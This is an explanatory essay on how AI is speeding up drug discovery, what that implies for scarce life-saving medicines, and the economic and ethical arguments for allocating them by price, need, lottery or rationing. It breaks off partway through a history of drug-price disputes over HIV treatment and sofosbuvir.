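# Allocating scarce life-saving medicines discovered by AI

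## What would be scarce if AI discovers new medicines?

Medical ethics and health policy both address who should receive a treatment when there is too little of it for everyone it could save. Doctors and governments have faced this problem with dialysis machines, donor organs, wartime penicillin and COVID-19 vaccines. One allocation rule gives the treatment to whoever pays most. Others favour the patients in most danger or those who would gain most, choose by lottery, or let a government put some of its citizens first.

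Companies now use artificial intelligence (AI) to look for medicines. An AI-discovered medicine is one whose biological target or molecule researchers found or designed largely with AI. There is no agreed threshold for how much AI use qualifies, and people in the industry argue over the label drug by drug. Faster discovery would reduce a shortage only if slow discovery was limiting supply. Often, manufacturing capacity, hospital beds, patents or insurers' budgets limit it instead.

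### From target to approved medicine

Most new medicines begin with a target, usually a protein whose activity contributes to a disease. Researchers look for a molecule that acts on the target and test it in cells and animals. A molecule that does well becomes a preclinical candidate, and after further safety studies the developer asks a regulator for permission to test it in people.

In Phase 1 the developer gives the drug to 20 to 100 people to learn whether it is safe and at what dose. Phase 2 enrols up to several hundred patients and looks for signs that the drug works. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in 300 to 3,000 patients, over one to four years. The developer then applies for approval, in the United States from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to FDA figures collected in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, about 70% of drugs get through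 Phase 1, 33% through Phase 2 and 25% to 30% through Phase 3. At those rates, 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that start Phase 1 get through all three phases. *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier*, a review of AI methods for designing molecules, puts the share that wins approval at 7.9%. According to the same review, it takes 10 to 15 years to get from target to approval, with a median of 8.3 years for the clinical part alone.

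AI has sped up the work that comes before the first human trial. Software can search biological data for targets, predict the shape of a protein and propose molecules to fit it, so chemists have to make far fewer of them. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company that builds its own AI systems, reports that the 22 candidates it nominated from 2021 to 2024 took 12 to 18 months on average, against 2.5 to 4 years by older methods, and that each project required making only 60 to 200 molecules. Santoro (2026) cites an Insilico project that went from target to candidate in about eighteen months for roughly $2.6 million, and puts the older norm at four to six years. The Insilico figures are the company's own. *AI Drug Discovery Systems Could Strengthen Biopharmaceutical Innovation*, from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, cites a more modest finding across several companies. Of 15 AI-assisted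 candidates that reached trials, 5 did so in under four years, compared with the usual five to six.

If discovery takes four to six years and clinical development takes 8.3, a patient waits 12 to 14 years for a new molecule. Cutting discovery to eighteen months would shorten the wait by between a fifth and a third, to just under ten years, about 85% of which would be clinical development.

New uses for old drugs are a different matter. ITIF also describes Robin, an AI system that reads the scientific literature, forms hypotheses and analyses laboratory data while people run the experiments. Robin picked out ripasudil, a glaucoma drug, as a possible treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. American physicians may prescribe an approved drug for any condition, so a discovery of this kind can reach patients quickly. Marginal Revolution's *AI and the FDA*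 gives the example of dexamethasone, an existing drug that physicians began prescribing for COVID-19 within hours of the trial evidence that it worked. (Even there, somebody had to run the trial.)

### Where AI-discovered medicines stand

By December 2026, no AI-discovered medicine had full FDA approval. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a pill for plaque psoriasis from the Japanese company Takeda. In two Phase 3 trials, 69% to 71% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. The FDA should decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

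Zasocitinib is a poor guide to allocating life-saving drugs, because psoriasis rarely kills and patients already have other pills for it. It also may not be an AI-discovered medicine. Reuters credited AI in its headline, *Takeda's AI-crafted psoriasis pill succeeds in late-stage studies* (2025). But Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered the drug, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, and its research president has said that "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use".

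Rentosertib has a better claim on both counts. It is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a progressive scarring of the lungs that affects about 5 million people worldwide and has a median survival of three to four years. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* describes how Insilico's researchers used AI to identify the target, a protein called TNIK, and to generate the molecule that blocks it.

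The evidence that it works comes from a Phase 2a trial, a small early test in patients. Investigators enrolled 71 people at 22 sites in China and randomly assigned them in equal proportions to a placebo or one of three doses: 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking what. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, treatment lasted 12 weeks and patients stayed on their usual medicines. The trial mainly tested safety, and side effects occurred at similar rates in all four groups. Forced vital capacity, the volume of air a person can blow out after a full breath, rose by a mean of 98.4 mL in patients on 60 mg once a day and fell by a mean of 20.3 mL in those on placebo.

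That is a gap of about 119 mL over three months between groups of some 18 patients each. The result is promising, but the groups were small, as the lead investigator, Zuojun Xu, pointed out, and a 12-week trial could not show whether patients on the drug live longer. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that it had dosed the first patient in Phase 3. The company plans to give about 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres either rentosertib or a placebo for a year, and the trial registry lists October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results.

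One other product is as far along. It is Generate Biomedicines' antibody for severe asthma, which the company describes as optimised with AI, and its two Phase 3 trials should report in late 2028 or early 2029. Many other candidates have been dropped or have failed. Recursion, one of the field's most prominent companies, dropped its lead AI-discovered programme in 2025 when the first signs of benefit did not last. Bilodeau (2026) reported in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that a drug for the nerve disease ALS, which Verge Genomics had identified with AI, failed to get past an early trial. IntuitionLabs reports that the software company Schrödinger stopped work on a drug in August 2025 after two treatment-related deaths.

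### What the success rates imply

The most cited count of results comes from the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, which followed molecules from companies built around AI. *Redefining drug discovery* reports that 24 of these molecules had completed Phase 1 by the end of 2023 and 21 had succeeded, a rate of 80–90%, compared with 40–65% for the industry historically. Ten had completed Phase 2 and four had succeeded, which is about the usual share. None had a Phase 3 record, so BCG assumed the historical rate for that stage. On this assumption, the chance that a drug entering trials reaches the market roughly doubles, from 5–10% to 9–18%.

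*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* gives the usual explanation for why AI would help so much in Phase 1 and not in Phase 2. Phase 1 mostly tests whether the body absorbs, tolerates and clears the molecule, while Phase 2 tests whether acting on the molecule's target will change the course of the disease. A model can learn from chemistry's firm rules and large stores of data, but both are much patchier in disease biology.

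But ten molecules is a small sample. Four successes in ten are statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%, so the count cannot show whether AI makes a difference in Phase 2. In BCG's own summary, *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?*, Jayanth still expects gains in Phases 2 and 3, because many companies have turned to choosing targets.

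The Phase 1 figure is based on more molecules. But *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* relays Bender and colleagues' point that most AI programmes have targeted well-established biology, where safety problems are less likely. Some of the gain may therefore come from picking easier problems. Khairil, Koay and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Drug Discovery*, put the approval odds of AI-assisted drugs within the ordinary range of 8% to 12%. Their range overlaps with BCG's, so the disagreement is smaller than it seems. The health-data company IQVIA (2026) sees an effect on success rates among small companies that adopted AI early, but none yet on the industry's overall speed.

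Nobody in this argument disputes where the remaining delay and cost lie. Santoro gives average costs of about $4 million for a Phase 1 study, $13 million for Phase 2, and $20 million or often far more for Phase 3. The $2.6 billion that people commonly quote for a single approved drug is so much larger because it includes the failures. (A more recent estimate is $879 million.)

Improving only the Phase 1 success rate also sends more drugs into the more expensive stages. Suppose 100 molecules enter trials, half pass Phase 1, and 40% of those pass Phase 2. Then 50 molecules need a Phase 2 trial and 20 pass it. If the Phase 1 rate rises to 85% and the Phase 2 rate stays the same, 85 molecules need a Phase 2 trial, 34 pass, and 51 fail instead of 30. Patients get more good drugs, but Phase 2 trials need 70% more places, doctors and money.

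### Why patients go without

Physical scarcity exists when there are fewer doses, treatment slots or trained staff than patients who need them, whatever the price. Price-made scarcity exists when manufacturers could cheaply make more of a medicine, but its price or a payer's budget keeps patients from getting it. A new medicine can be scarce in both ways, either at once or in turn.

Manufacturing capacity is the most obvious physical limit, and it restricts some products much more than others. Rentosertib is a small molecule, the kind of drug that chemists can synthesise in bulk. At 60 mg a day, a patient would need about 22 grams of the active ingredient a year. The Phase 3 trial would use at most about 7 kilograms at that dose, while treating all 5 million patients would take some 110 tonnes a year. A company can build enough capacity for that, but it has little reason to before it knows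 that the drug works. Antibodies are harder to make because manufacturers grow them in living cells, in specialised plants that take years to build. Faster discovery does not add capacity at these plants. It could ease the shortage if it finds a pill that does an antibody's job, but it would worsen the shortage if several new antibodies compete for the same tanks.

Some treatments cannot be stockpiled. In CAR-T therapy, used against certain blood cancers, a hospital collects a patient's own immune cells, a laboratory re-engineers them to attack the cancer, and the hospital infuses them back some weeks later. Each patient needs a separate production run, a hospital bed and specially trained staff. An AI system that designed better therapies of this kind would lengthen the queue for treatment without increasing the capacity of laboratories or hospitals to provide it.

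Places in trials are scarce too, and before approval a trial is usually the only way to get a drug. Rentosertib's Phase 3 trial has about 320 places, all in China, for a disease with 5 million patients, and some participants will receive a placebo. A lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start of Phase 3 if all goes well. Median survival with the disease is also three to four years, so around half of the patients diagnosed when the trial began may die before doctors can prescribe the drug.

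A faster flow of candidates makes trial places scarcer, because more drugs compete for the same patients, investigators and money. Schoenhaus, quoted in Fortune (2025), attributed the slow arrival of AI drugs more to scarce funding and high interest rates than to the technology. The regulator could become another bottleneck. The policy writer Dean Ball, whom Marginal Revolution quotes with approval, expects record backlogs at the FDA once AI-found drugs arrive in large numbers. But review can be fast. BioCentury's *Six first-in-class approvals in August* (2026) reports that the FDA approved the cancer drug daraxonrasib 40 days after its maker applied, under a voucher scheme for national priorities. Such a scheme speeds up review, which comes after years of trials.

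Scarcity caused by high prices usually starts with exclusivity, a period in which patents or drug regulation keep competitors from selling the same medicine. A seller without competitors can charge far more than the medicine costs to make. Faster discovery can worsen this scarcity or ease it. It can ease it because exclusivity covers one medicine, not the whole disease, so a rival can compete with a different molecule, which AI makes easier to find. Zasocitinib, if the FDA approves it, will be the first direct competitor to Sotyktu, a pill from Bristol Myers Squibb that acts on the same target.

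Santoro, by contrast, worries about the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gives American companies exclusivity for treating rare diseases. More than 650 therapies have reached patients under the Act. He argues that cheap drug candidates will make it easier for firms to divide a common disease into rare sub-types and win exclusivity for a drug that becomes a best-seller. It is a separate question whether cheaper discovery is a reason to change the patent rules themselves.

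Medicines can also be scarce because insurers and public health services, which buy them for patients, have limited budgets. Many of these payers compare medicines using the quality-adjusted life-year (QALY), which is one year in full health or the equivalent, such as two years at half of full health. Suppose a payer will spend up to $50,000 per QALY, and a new medicine at that price adds 20,000 QALYs a year across its patients. The medicine costs the payer $1 billion a year. If AI helps to deliver ten such medicines at once, they cost $10 billion a year, even though each meets the payer's standard of good value. Limited budgets are the cause of scarcity that faster discovery is most certain to worsen, unless the new medicines replace care that costs even more.

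Repurposed drugs largely avoid these problems. Factories already make them, doctors know their side effects, and exclusivity has expired for many of the older ones. A sudden rise in demand can still cause a temporary shortage.

### How long would a shortage last?

In October 2024 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. That period begins only when AI surpasses Nobel laureates across most fields, so slow clinical results up to 2026 do not refute his prediction. He also argued that clinical trials take so long largely because most drugs barely work, and that trials can confirm a large effect faster.

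In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. Their argument is about AI in general, but in medicine those organisations would be trial centres, regulators, manufacturers, hospitals and payers.

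If Amodei is right, a shortage of any single medicine might not last long, because a better or more easily made successor could arrive within a year or two. But many medicines would arrive together and compete for the same factories, wards and budgets, so the number of patients waiting for a medicine that already exists could be highest when progress is fastest. If Kapoor and his co-authors are right, fewer medicines arrive at a time, and each shortage lasts as long as it takes to build a plant, train staff or wait for exclusivity to end, which can be a decade or more.

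For medicines, the record so far fits the institutional view better. Some companies have cut discovery times by half or more, but the industry as a whole is no faster. A run of drugs with effects so large that small trials are enough to show they work could change this, but the BCG figures show no sign of one yet. Under both forecasts, a medicine exists for some time before everyone it would save can get it.

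### An invented example: 100 courses for 400 patients

Suppose a manufacturer has made 100 courses of a new medicine. One course treats one patient, half a course does nothing, and no more courses will arrive in time. Four groups, each with 100 patients, need the medicine, and group D is the richest.

| Group | Risk of death without the medicine | Risk of death with it | Years gained per life saved | Lives saved if the group gets all 100 courses | Years gained if the group gets all 100 courses |
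|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 5 | 30 | 150 |
| B | 60% | 10% | 20 | 50 | 1,000 |
| C | 20% | 5% | 70 | 15 | 1,050 |
| D | 50% | 20% | 15 | 30 | 450 |

The last two columns are calculated from the others. In group B, 60 of 100 patients die without the medicine and 10 die with it, so 100 courses save 50 lives. Each life saved adds 20 years, for a total of 1,000 years. To keep the sums simple, every year gained is assumed to be in full health, so it counts as one QALY.

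Urgency is how likely a patient is to die soon without treatment, and group A is the most urgent. Expected benefit is how much the treatment improves a patient's chance of survival or adds to their expected years of life. These two measures of benefit rank the groups differently. A patient in group B gains the most in chance of survival, 50 percentage points. A patient in group C gains only 15 points but gains the most expected years, 10.5 compared with 10 for a patient in group B. Patients in groups A and D gain equally in chance of survival but differ in nearly everything else.

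Without the medicine, 220 of the 400 patients die. A course for everyone would reduce that to 95, saving 125 lives. With 100 courses, any allocation rule can save at most 50 of those lives, by giving every course to group B. The other 75 deaths result from the shortage itself. Nobody can prevent them in time if the shortage is physical, but they were preventable if the manufacturer could have made 400 courses cheaply and the price was the obstacle.

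## Should a scarce medicine go to those who will pay most?

Most scarce goods go to whoever will pay for them, and economists have good reasons to defend this. As the price of a good rises, people who care little about it drop out until there is enough for the rest, and no official has to judge who wants it more. Weitzman (1977), in *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective in Getting a Commodity*, calls this advantage of price its "built-in selectivity". An equal ration lacks it, and so gives some people too much and others too little.

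If a scarce medicine isn't allocated by price, it has to be allocated some other way. BITRE, an Australian government research bureau, lists some common substitutes for price, including waiting time, past market share and, at some good schools, having a parent who went there. Queues are a bad way to distribute medicine because the sickest patients are the least able to stand in line, and the hours patients spend waiting benefit nobody, whereas money goes to someone who can use it.

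A high price can also increase supply, though how much depends on the industry, according to Interfluidity's *Price rationing* (2023). A jump in demand mostly brings more goods when many firms compete, but when few do, it mostly raises prices and inequality does more harm. Exclusivity usually leaves a new medicine with one seller, and new capacity can take years to build, so in the first months of a shortage a high price mainly determines who gets the existing courses of treatment.

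Hardly anyone wanted to allocate COVID-19 vaccines by price. Axios' *An economic tradeoff everyone agrees on* (2020) reported that no one was seriously proposing to sell places at the front of the vaccine queue. Two months later AIER (2021), an American free-market institute, published a plan for an auction. People could bid for early vaccination for themselves or someone else, and each bidder would pay for the delay their bid caused others. If a coffee shop's bid moved its employee Alice ahead of Bob, the shop would pay the cost of Bob's wait, measured by what Bob, his family and his insurer had bid.

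Econlib's *Who gains under non-price rationing* argues that pricing would have got vaccines out faster and saved lives, because American states lost so much time arguing over fair distribution. But this is an argument for a simple rule, and one that doesn't charge patients can also be simple, such as vaccinating by age, which requires only a date of birth.

Like all such sales, the auction puts poor people at a disadvantage. If Bob and his family are poor and he has no insurer, their bids will be small, and the coffee shop can pay almost nothing to delay him.

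### What a bid measures

Willingness to pay depends on how much a person wants the good and how much they would miss the money. Suppose a medicine would raise each of two patients' chances of survival by 50 percentage points. One patient has $2 million and would pay $400,000 for it. The other has $20,000 and would pay $15,000. The first bid is more than 25 times the second, though both patients need the medicine equally.

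Differences in wealth matter a great deal when people bid for life-saving medicines, though they hardly matter for cheap goods. Many people would give most of what they own to stay alive, so their bids mainly measure how much they own.

In the invented example, selling to the highest bidders gives all 100 courses to group D, the richest. That saves 30 lives, 20 fewer than giving the courses to group B, and 450 life-years, 600 fewer than giving them to group C. Giving all 400 patients the same one-in-four chance would save slightly more lives, about 31 on average. If the groups were equally rich and bid in line with their gain in survival, B would win the auction, so differences in wealth alone can lead to 20 more deaths.

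*Democracy and markets* reports the economist Amartya Sen's finding that famines have usually happened because people could no longer afford grain, not because there was too little of it. When price makes a medicine scarce, patients likewise go without because they can't afford it, even if there is enough for them.

### Weitzman's comparison of price and rations

Weitzman asked when the distortion from wealth is bad enough to make equal rations the better method. He assumed a fixed supply and a good that people can use in larger or smaller amounts, such as a painkiller.

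People in his model differ in two respects. Their need, ε, is how much more or less of the good they would buy than others with the same income, and it averages zero. The value they place on an extra dollar, λ, is high for the poor and low for the rich, and it averages one. At price p, a person buys

x = A − Bλp + ε

Here A is the average amount people would take if the good were free, and B measures how strongly price reduces that amount. The price is multiplied by λ because $10 is a bigger sacrifice for a poor person than for a rich one.

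Weitzman defined the ideal allocation as what people would buy at the market-clearing price if they all had the same income. With a supply of x̄ per person, each person's ideal share is x̄ + ε, where ε adjusts for their need. He scored each method by the average squared gap between what people get and this ideal, so a few large errors can count for more than many small ones.

An equal ration gives everyone x̄. It misses each person's ideal by ε, so its loss is the variance of need, V[ε]. At the market-clearing price p̂, purchases do respond to need, but they miss the ideal by Bp̂(λ − 1), an error that depends only on income. The market's loss is therefore B²p̂²V[λ]. The advantage of price over rations is the difference between the two losses:

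δ = V[ε] − B²p̂²V[λ]

Selling the medicine works better than giving everyone an equal ration when needs vary widely and incomes are fairly equal, which makes δ positive. It works worse when needs are similar and incomes are very unequal.

For example, let A be 10 and B be 1, with 6 doses a week available per patient. The clearing price is then 4. Each row of the table represents a quarter of the patients. In case 1, needs vary widely (ε is 3 or −3) and incomes are close (λ is 0.75 or 1.25). In case 2, needs are similar (ε is 1 or −1) and incomes are far apart (λ is 0.25 or 1.75).

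| Patient | Case 1: ideal doses | Case 1: doses bought | Case 2: ideal doses | Case 2: doses bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High need, rich | 9 | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| High need, poor | 9 | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Low need, rich | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Low need, poor | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 |

In case 1, a ration of 6 doses is 3 away from every patient's ideal, a loss of 9, while the market allocation is only 1 away, a loss of 1. In case 2 the losses are reversed, and the market gives a rich patient with low need twice as many doses as a poor patient with high need.

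A seller could not tell the two cases apart from total sales alone, because in both a quarter of the patients buy 10 doses, a quarter 8, a quarter 4 and a quarter 2. Telling them apart requires comparing patients with the same income. Weitzman rewrote his formula to make this comparison. In this version, δ is twice the variance of purchases among people with the same income, minus the variance among everyone, which gives 18 − 10 = 8 in case 1 and 2 − 10 = −8 in case 2.

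He also noted that a higher clearing price strengthens the case for rationing. In his model, Bp̂ equals A − x̄, the shortfall per person if the good were free. Doubling the shortfall therefore quadruples the market's loss but does not change the ration's loss. The market does worst when the shortage is severe and the country is unequal, and many new life-saving medicines would arrive in roughly those conditions.

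But the model fits such medicines only loosely. In the invented example, half a course does nothing, so officials would have to give patients equal chances rather than equal shares. "Need" in the model means what a patient would buy, and a dying patient may desperately want a treatment that will probably fail. Weitzman also assumed that need and income are unrelated. If poorer people tend to be sicker, illness raises their purchases while poverty lowers them, and neither effect is visible in sales figures. He also left out the money that buyers pay, though he warned that its use might matter more than anything in the model. It could help flood victims or, as he put it, end up with "an oil billionaire".

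### Selling some and giving some away

A public authority can choose a scheme between a pure sale and equal rations. In *Redistributive Allocation Mechanisms*, Akbarpour, Dworczak and Kominers (2023) worked out the best scheme for a designer who cares about inequality but cannot see who is badly off. In their model, each person knows privately how much they are willing to pay and has a label the designer can check, such as an income bracket. Each person also has a welfare weight, which is the social value of giving them one dollar. The designer cannot observe this weight or learn it by asking, since everybody would claim hardship, so the designer has to estimate it from people's labels and what they choose to buy.

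Depending on the good, the amount people will pay may mainly reflect how much they want it or how much money they have. If one person would pay $10 for a cinema ticket and another $1, the first probably likes the film more. If one would pay $500,000 for a house and the other $50,000, the second is probably poorer. Akbarpour and colleagues compare an important medical treatment to the house, because a patient willing to pay little for the treatment is more likely to be poor.

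Selling everything at the market price is best when the revenue has a good use and willingness to pay is a poor indicator of hardship. They think these conditions hold for many goods, perhaps most. Giving some of the supply away is best when a dollar would do more good in the hands of an identifiable group than in the public budget, everyone in that group wants the good, and the designer cannot send them cash instead. The free units should be the lower-quality ones, which for a medicine could mean later treatment. Group members who want better quality can buy it for less than the market price.

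Giving the group everything free is harder to justify. Suppose the designer has one extra unit and can either sell it to the group's highest bidder or give it to a random member. If willingness to pay in the group is spread evenly between $1,000 and $2,000, and every member's welfare counts equally, the sale brings in $2,000 and the gift is worth $1,500 to the average recipient. Free distribution is then best only if a dollar to the group is worth at least a third more than a dollar of revenue. If willingness to pay instead runs from zero to $2,000, the gift is worth only $1,000 on average, so a dollar to the group must be worth at least twice as much as a dollar of revenue.

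If cash can reach the group, the condition always fails, and the designer should sell to at least the highest bidders and hand out the proceeds. However, Akbarpour and colleagues cite survey evidence that Americans support giving poor people goods much more than giving them money.

Even when cash transfers are possible, a mixed scheme can be best if low bids are a strong sign of hardship. The designer might sell prompt treatment at full price and offer everyone else either a cheap lottery ticket or cheap treatment after a longer wait. Richer patients pay to avoid the wait, so the discount goes mostly to poorer ones. Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour (2021) had already found in *Redistribution Through Markets* that price controls can beat a free market when buyers are unequal enough, even though the controls require rationing.

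The model has a serious defect when applied to life-saving medicine, as its designers acknowledge. Someone with no income has a willingness to pay of zero, so treating them has no value in the model, however high their welfare weight.

In *An Economic Framework for Vaccine Prioritization*, Akbarpour, Budish and colleagues (2023) applied the approach to vaccines, which protect others as well as the person treated. They found good reason to vaccinate front-line health workers first, at no charge, and to use prices among some of the remaining groups. Selling early doses to millionaires could be justified even if the millionaires' welfare counted for nothing, because the money could be used to help others.

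Their simplest example is a treatment that works well for vulnerable people and does little for others. Half the population is vulnerable, half is rich, and the two traits are unrelated. There is enough for 75% of the population, and nobody can tell whether someone else is vulnerable. A random draw reaches 75% of the vulnerable. If the treatment instead has a small price that all the rich will pay, and that the poor will pay only if they are vulnerable, the buyers are exactly 75% of the population and include every vulnerable person.

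The result holds only if the shortage is mild. If there were enough medicine for only half the population, the price would have to rise until the poor dropped out, and the sale would reach half of the vulnerable, no more than a random draw would. The result also depends on officials being unable to observe need. Akbarpour and colleagues say that prices become less useful as officials learn more about people. For a diagnosed disease such as pulmonary fibrosis, doctors can measure how ill a patient is with a breathing test, which is a much better guide to need than a bid.

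### Should life-saving goods be for sale at all?

Some critics would object to the sale even if the medicine went to the right patients. According to Dimand (2003), in *On Limiting the Domain of Inequality*, the economist James Tobin wanted to give cash to the poor and leave relative prices to the market, but to distribute "commodities essential to life" equally and outside the market. Tobin called this view specific egalitarianism in a 1970 essay with the same title as Dimand's. People can accept unequal incomes and still refuse to let those incomes decide who gets medical care.

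The philosopher Michael Walzer gives a different reason. According to Akbarpour and colleagues, he holds that need should govern access to health care, so ability to pay is the wrong criterion. Debra Satz, another philosopher, argues from consequences that society should limit a market that deepens inequality in something as important as health. Michael Sandel adds that putting a price on a good can change what it means to people, and Leon Kass argues that disgust at selling vaccines to millionaires may reflect a deeper moral truth.

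Economists usually reply to Tobin that cash transfers work better than non-market allocation. In theory, for any non-market allocation, some combination of market prices and cash transfers leaves everyone at least as well off. Weitzman accepted this in principle but thought it of little use for policy, because the compensation is "practically never paid".

When a medicine's supply is fixed, giving poorer patients cash may also fail to get them treated, because richer patients can still outbid them. Suppose each patient in group D can bid $300,000 and the 300 poorer patients can bid $50,000 each. Giving each poorer patient $100,000 would cost $30 million. D would still buy all 100 courses, but the price of each would rise from just over $50,000 to just over $150,000. The seller would collect $10 million more, and exactly the same patients would be treated. The others would keep their grants,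 but money is poor compensation for dying. Cash grants work much better when manufacturers can respond by making more, so the case for them is strongest when the medicine is scarce only because of its price, provided the seller does not just raise that price.

Akbarpour and colleagues answer Satz by pointing to the revenue. Early sales to the rich make access less equal at first, but the money can buy doses for the poor and leave health more equal in the end. If extra courses cost $2,000 each, three sales at $200,000 would pay for the 300 that the example lacks. This works only if someone can make those courses in time and the money actually goes to making them, and a private seller has no duty to spend it that way. A government could also find the same $600,000 from taxes without selling anyone a place. (Whether high prices are needed to reward research is a separate question.)

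They reply to Walzer that a moderate price may serve his own principle by helping to identify need, though they concede that a very high price probably would not. They accept that economic arguments have no force against Sandel and Kass. Walzer has the stronger argument where doctors can identify need directly, because a price then mainly adds information about wealth.

A government could also guarantee everyone a "decent basic minimum" of care and let markets distribute the rest. *Equity of Access to Health Care* examines proposals of this kind. But no government can guarantee a medicine to 400 patients when only 100 courses exist.

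### Resale by the recipients

If officials give the courses away, they must also decide whether recipients may sell them. The argument for resale is that both parties agree to it. Weitzman granted that, by the usual economic standard, everyone gains when people can trade ration tickets in what he called a "white market", but he added that the good may not go to those who need it most.

Suppose a patient in group B receives a free course and sells it to a patient in group D for $200,000. The seller's chance of survival falls from 90% to 40%, and the buyer's rises from 50% to 80%. Both may prefer the deal, but each such sale reduces the expected number of survivors by 0.2. If all 100 courses ended up in group D, they would save 30 lives, as in the auction, but the money would go to the original recipients instead of the manufacturer.

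Resale would probably not go that far. A patient with $20,000 could not bid $200,000 for a course of the medicine, but might well refuse to sell one at that price. The patients most likely to sell are those in debt or with children to support. Satz and Sandel raise a similar worry about paying people to accept vaccines, since poverty can leave a person with little real choice.

Governments could allow limited trade by issuing tokens that patients exchange for treatment. Akbarpour and colleagues point out that fully tradable tokens amount to a market plus a cash grant, which makes willingness to pay depend less on wealth. But high-priority patients might sell their tokens while the price was high and go untreated, and the very rich could still buy early access without raising any public revenue.

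*Which allocation system is more effective in getting a commodity to those* (1996), which extends Weitzman's model, finds that the expense of distributing goods without resale makes rationing less efficient. A ban on resale still seems worth the expense for life-saving medicines, because each sale can move a course to someone who gains less from it, and a patient who no longer wants a course can return it for the next person. How hard a ban is to enforce depends on the product. Nobody can resell a CAR-T treatment made from their own cells, and a hospital can control a drug that it infuses, but pills such as rentosertib are much easier to resell.

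## What have disputes over drug prices shown?

In the auctions above, the supply was fixed, so the price determined who got a course but not how many patients got one. In many real disputes over drug prices, manufacturers could have made far more of the medicine than patients or their governments could afford. Three such disputes, over HIV treatment, a cure for hepatitis C and an injection that prevents HIV, show how far a price can exceed the cost of production and how long it takes to fall.

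### HIV treatment around 2000

In 1996 researchers reported at a conference in Vancouver that combinations of antiretroviral drugs could turn HIV infection from a fatal condition into a chronic one. The companies that held the patents charged $10,000 to $15,000 a year per patient. In 2000 only one in a thousand Africans with HIV had treatment, according to *Driving a decade of change* ('t Hoen, Berger and colleagues, 2011). (In 2011 Ellen 't Hoen ran the Medicines Patent Pool, which seeks licences for cheap copies, so this account comes from one side of the dispute.) HIV was killing about 8,000 people a day in the developing world, according to *The Role of Activism in Shaping Law and Policies* ('t Hoen, 2025).

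In early 2001 Cipla, an Indian maker of generic drugs, offered every country a three-drug combination for $350 per patient per year. Patent holders' lowest announced price for the same drugs was about $1,000, available only to some developing countries. Cipla was unlikely to sell at a loss, so production probably cost less than $350, or 3.5% of the original $10,000 price. Competition among generic makers later brought the cheapest first-line treatment down to $67.

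Cipla could copy the drugs because India did not grant patents on medicines until 2005, its deadline for doing so under TRIPS. This World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement requires members to grant 20-year patents in every field of technology.

In 1997 South Africa amended its Medicines Act to make cheap medicines easier to obtain. Early the next year, 41 drug companies and their trade association sued, arguing that the amendments violated the constitution and TRIPS. In 2001 the Treatment Action Campaign, a South African patients' movement, intervened with a brief on access to HIV treatment. The companies dropped the suit that April after a worldwide outcry.

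In November 2001 WTO members adopted the Doha Declaration, which affirmed that governments may apply TRIPS "to promote access to medicines for all". *Does the political will exist to bring quality-assured and affordable drugs* (2019) points out that the declaration expressly covers compulsory licences, by which a government lets another firm make a patented product without the owner's consent. *The Effects of Compulsory Licensing* explains that the owner is still entitled to compensation. TRIPS had allowed such licences from the start, and rich countries had issued them for decades. Canada alone issued 613 for medicines between 1969 and 1992. Developing countries had held back partly because they feared trade retaliation.

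By 2011, 17 low- and middle-income countries had used compulsory or government-use licences to get generic antiretrovirals. Brazil issued one for efavirenz in 2007 after negotiations with the patent holder failed. The licence saved the government about $30 million a year, according to *Compulsory Licenses for Cancer Drugs*. Some companies licensed generic makers voluntarily to avoid a compulsory licence.

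't Hoen and colleagues argue that a patent in India could cut off antiretrovirals for patients in countries with no patent on them, because most developing countries had no factories for the drugs and depended on imports. 't Hoen and colleagues were responding to people who doubted that patents were the obstacle, since a number of African countries had never granted any on these drugs.

The patent holders preferred differential pricing, charging each country according to what it can pay. In principle, poor countries then get a medicine cheaply while rich ones pay for research. But when companies negotiated country by country, prices did not reliably follow income. *Medicines and vaccines for the world's poorest* lists the average price of a year's treatment with one drug combination in several Latin American and Caribbean countries. In May 2001 Haiti, by far the poorest of them, paid $12,569,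 while Brazil paid $1,416. A year later Haiti's price had dropped to $1,484, but El Salvador still paid $5,583. Companies may also give doses away, as Novartis did by lottery with its gene therapy Zolgensma, but gifts reach few patients.

HIV treatment spread much more slowly than drug prices fell. Even after the first big price cuts, only 300,000 of the 6 million people who could have benefited immediately were getting the drugs. Poor countries needed money to buy them and staff to give them. Much of the money came from the Global Fund, an international partnership against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, and from PEPFAR, the American AIDS programme. Many clinics shifted work from doctors to nurses. By 2011 more than 5 million people in developing countries were on treatment, but over 9 million others who urgently needed it were not.

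### Sofosbuvir: a cure at $84,000

Hepatitis C is a viral infection that can slowly destroy the liver. In December 2013 the American company Gilead Sciences launched sofosbuvir, a pill that, combined with other drugs, cures more than 90% of patients with the common types of the virus. Gilead charged $84,000 for a 12-week course, or $1,000 a pill. In 2014 Andrew Hill and colleagues at British universities estimated that a course would cost between $68 and $136 to make.

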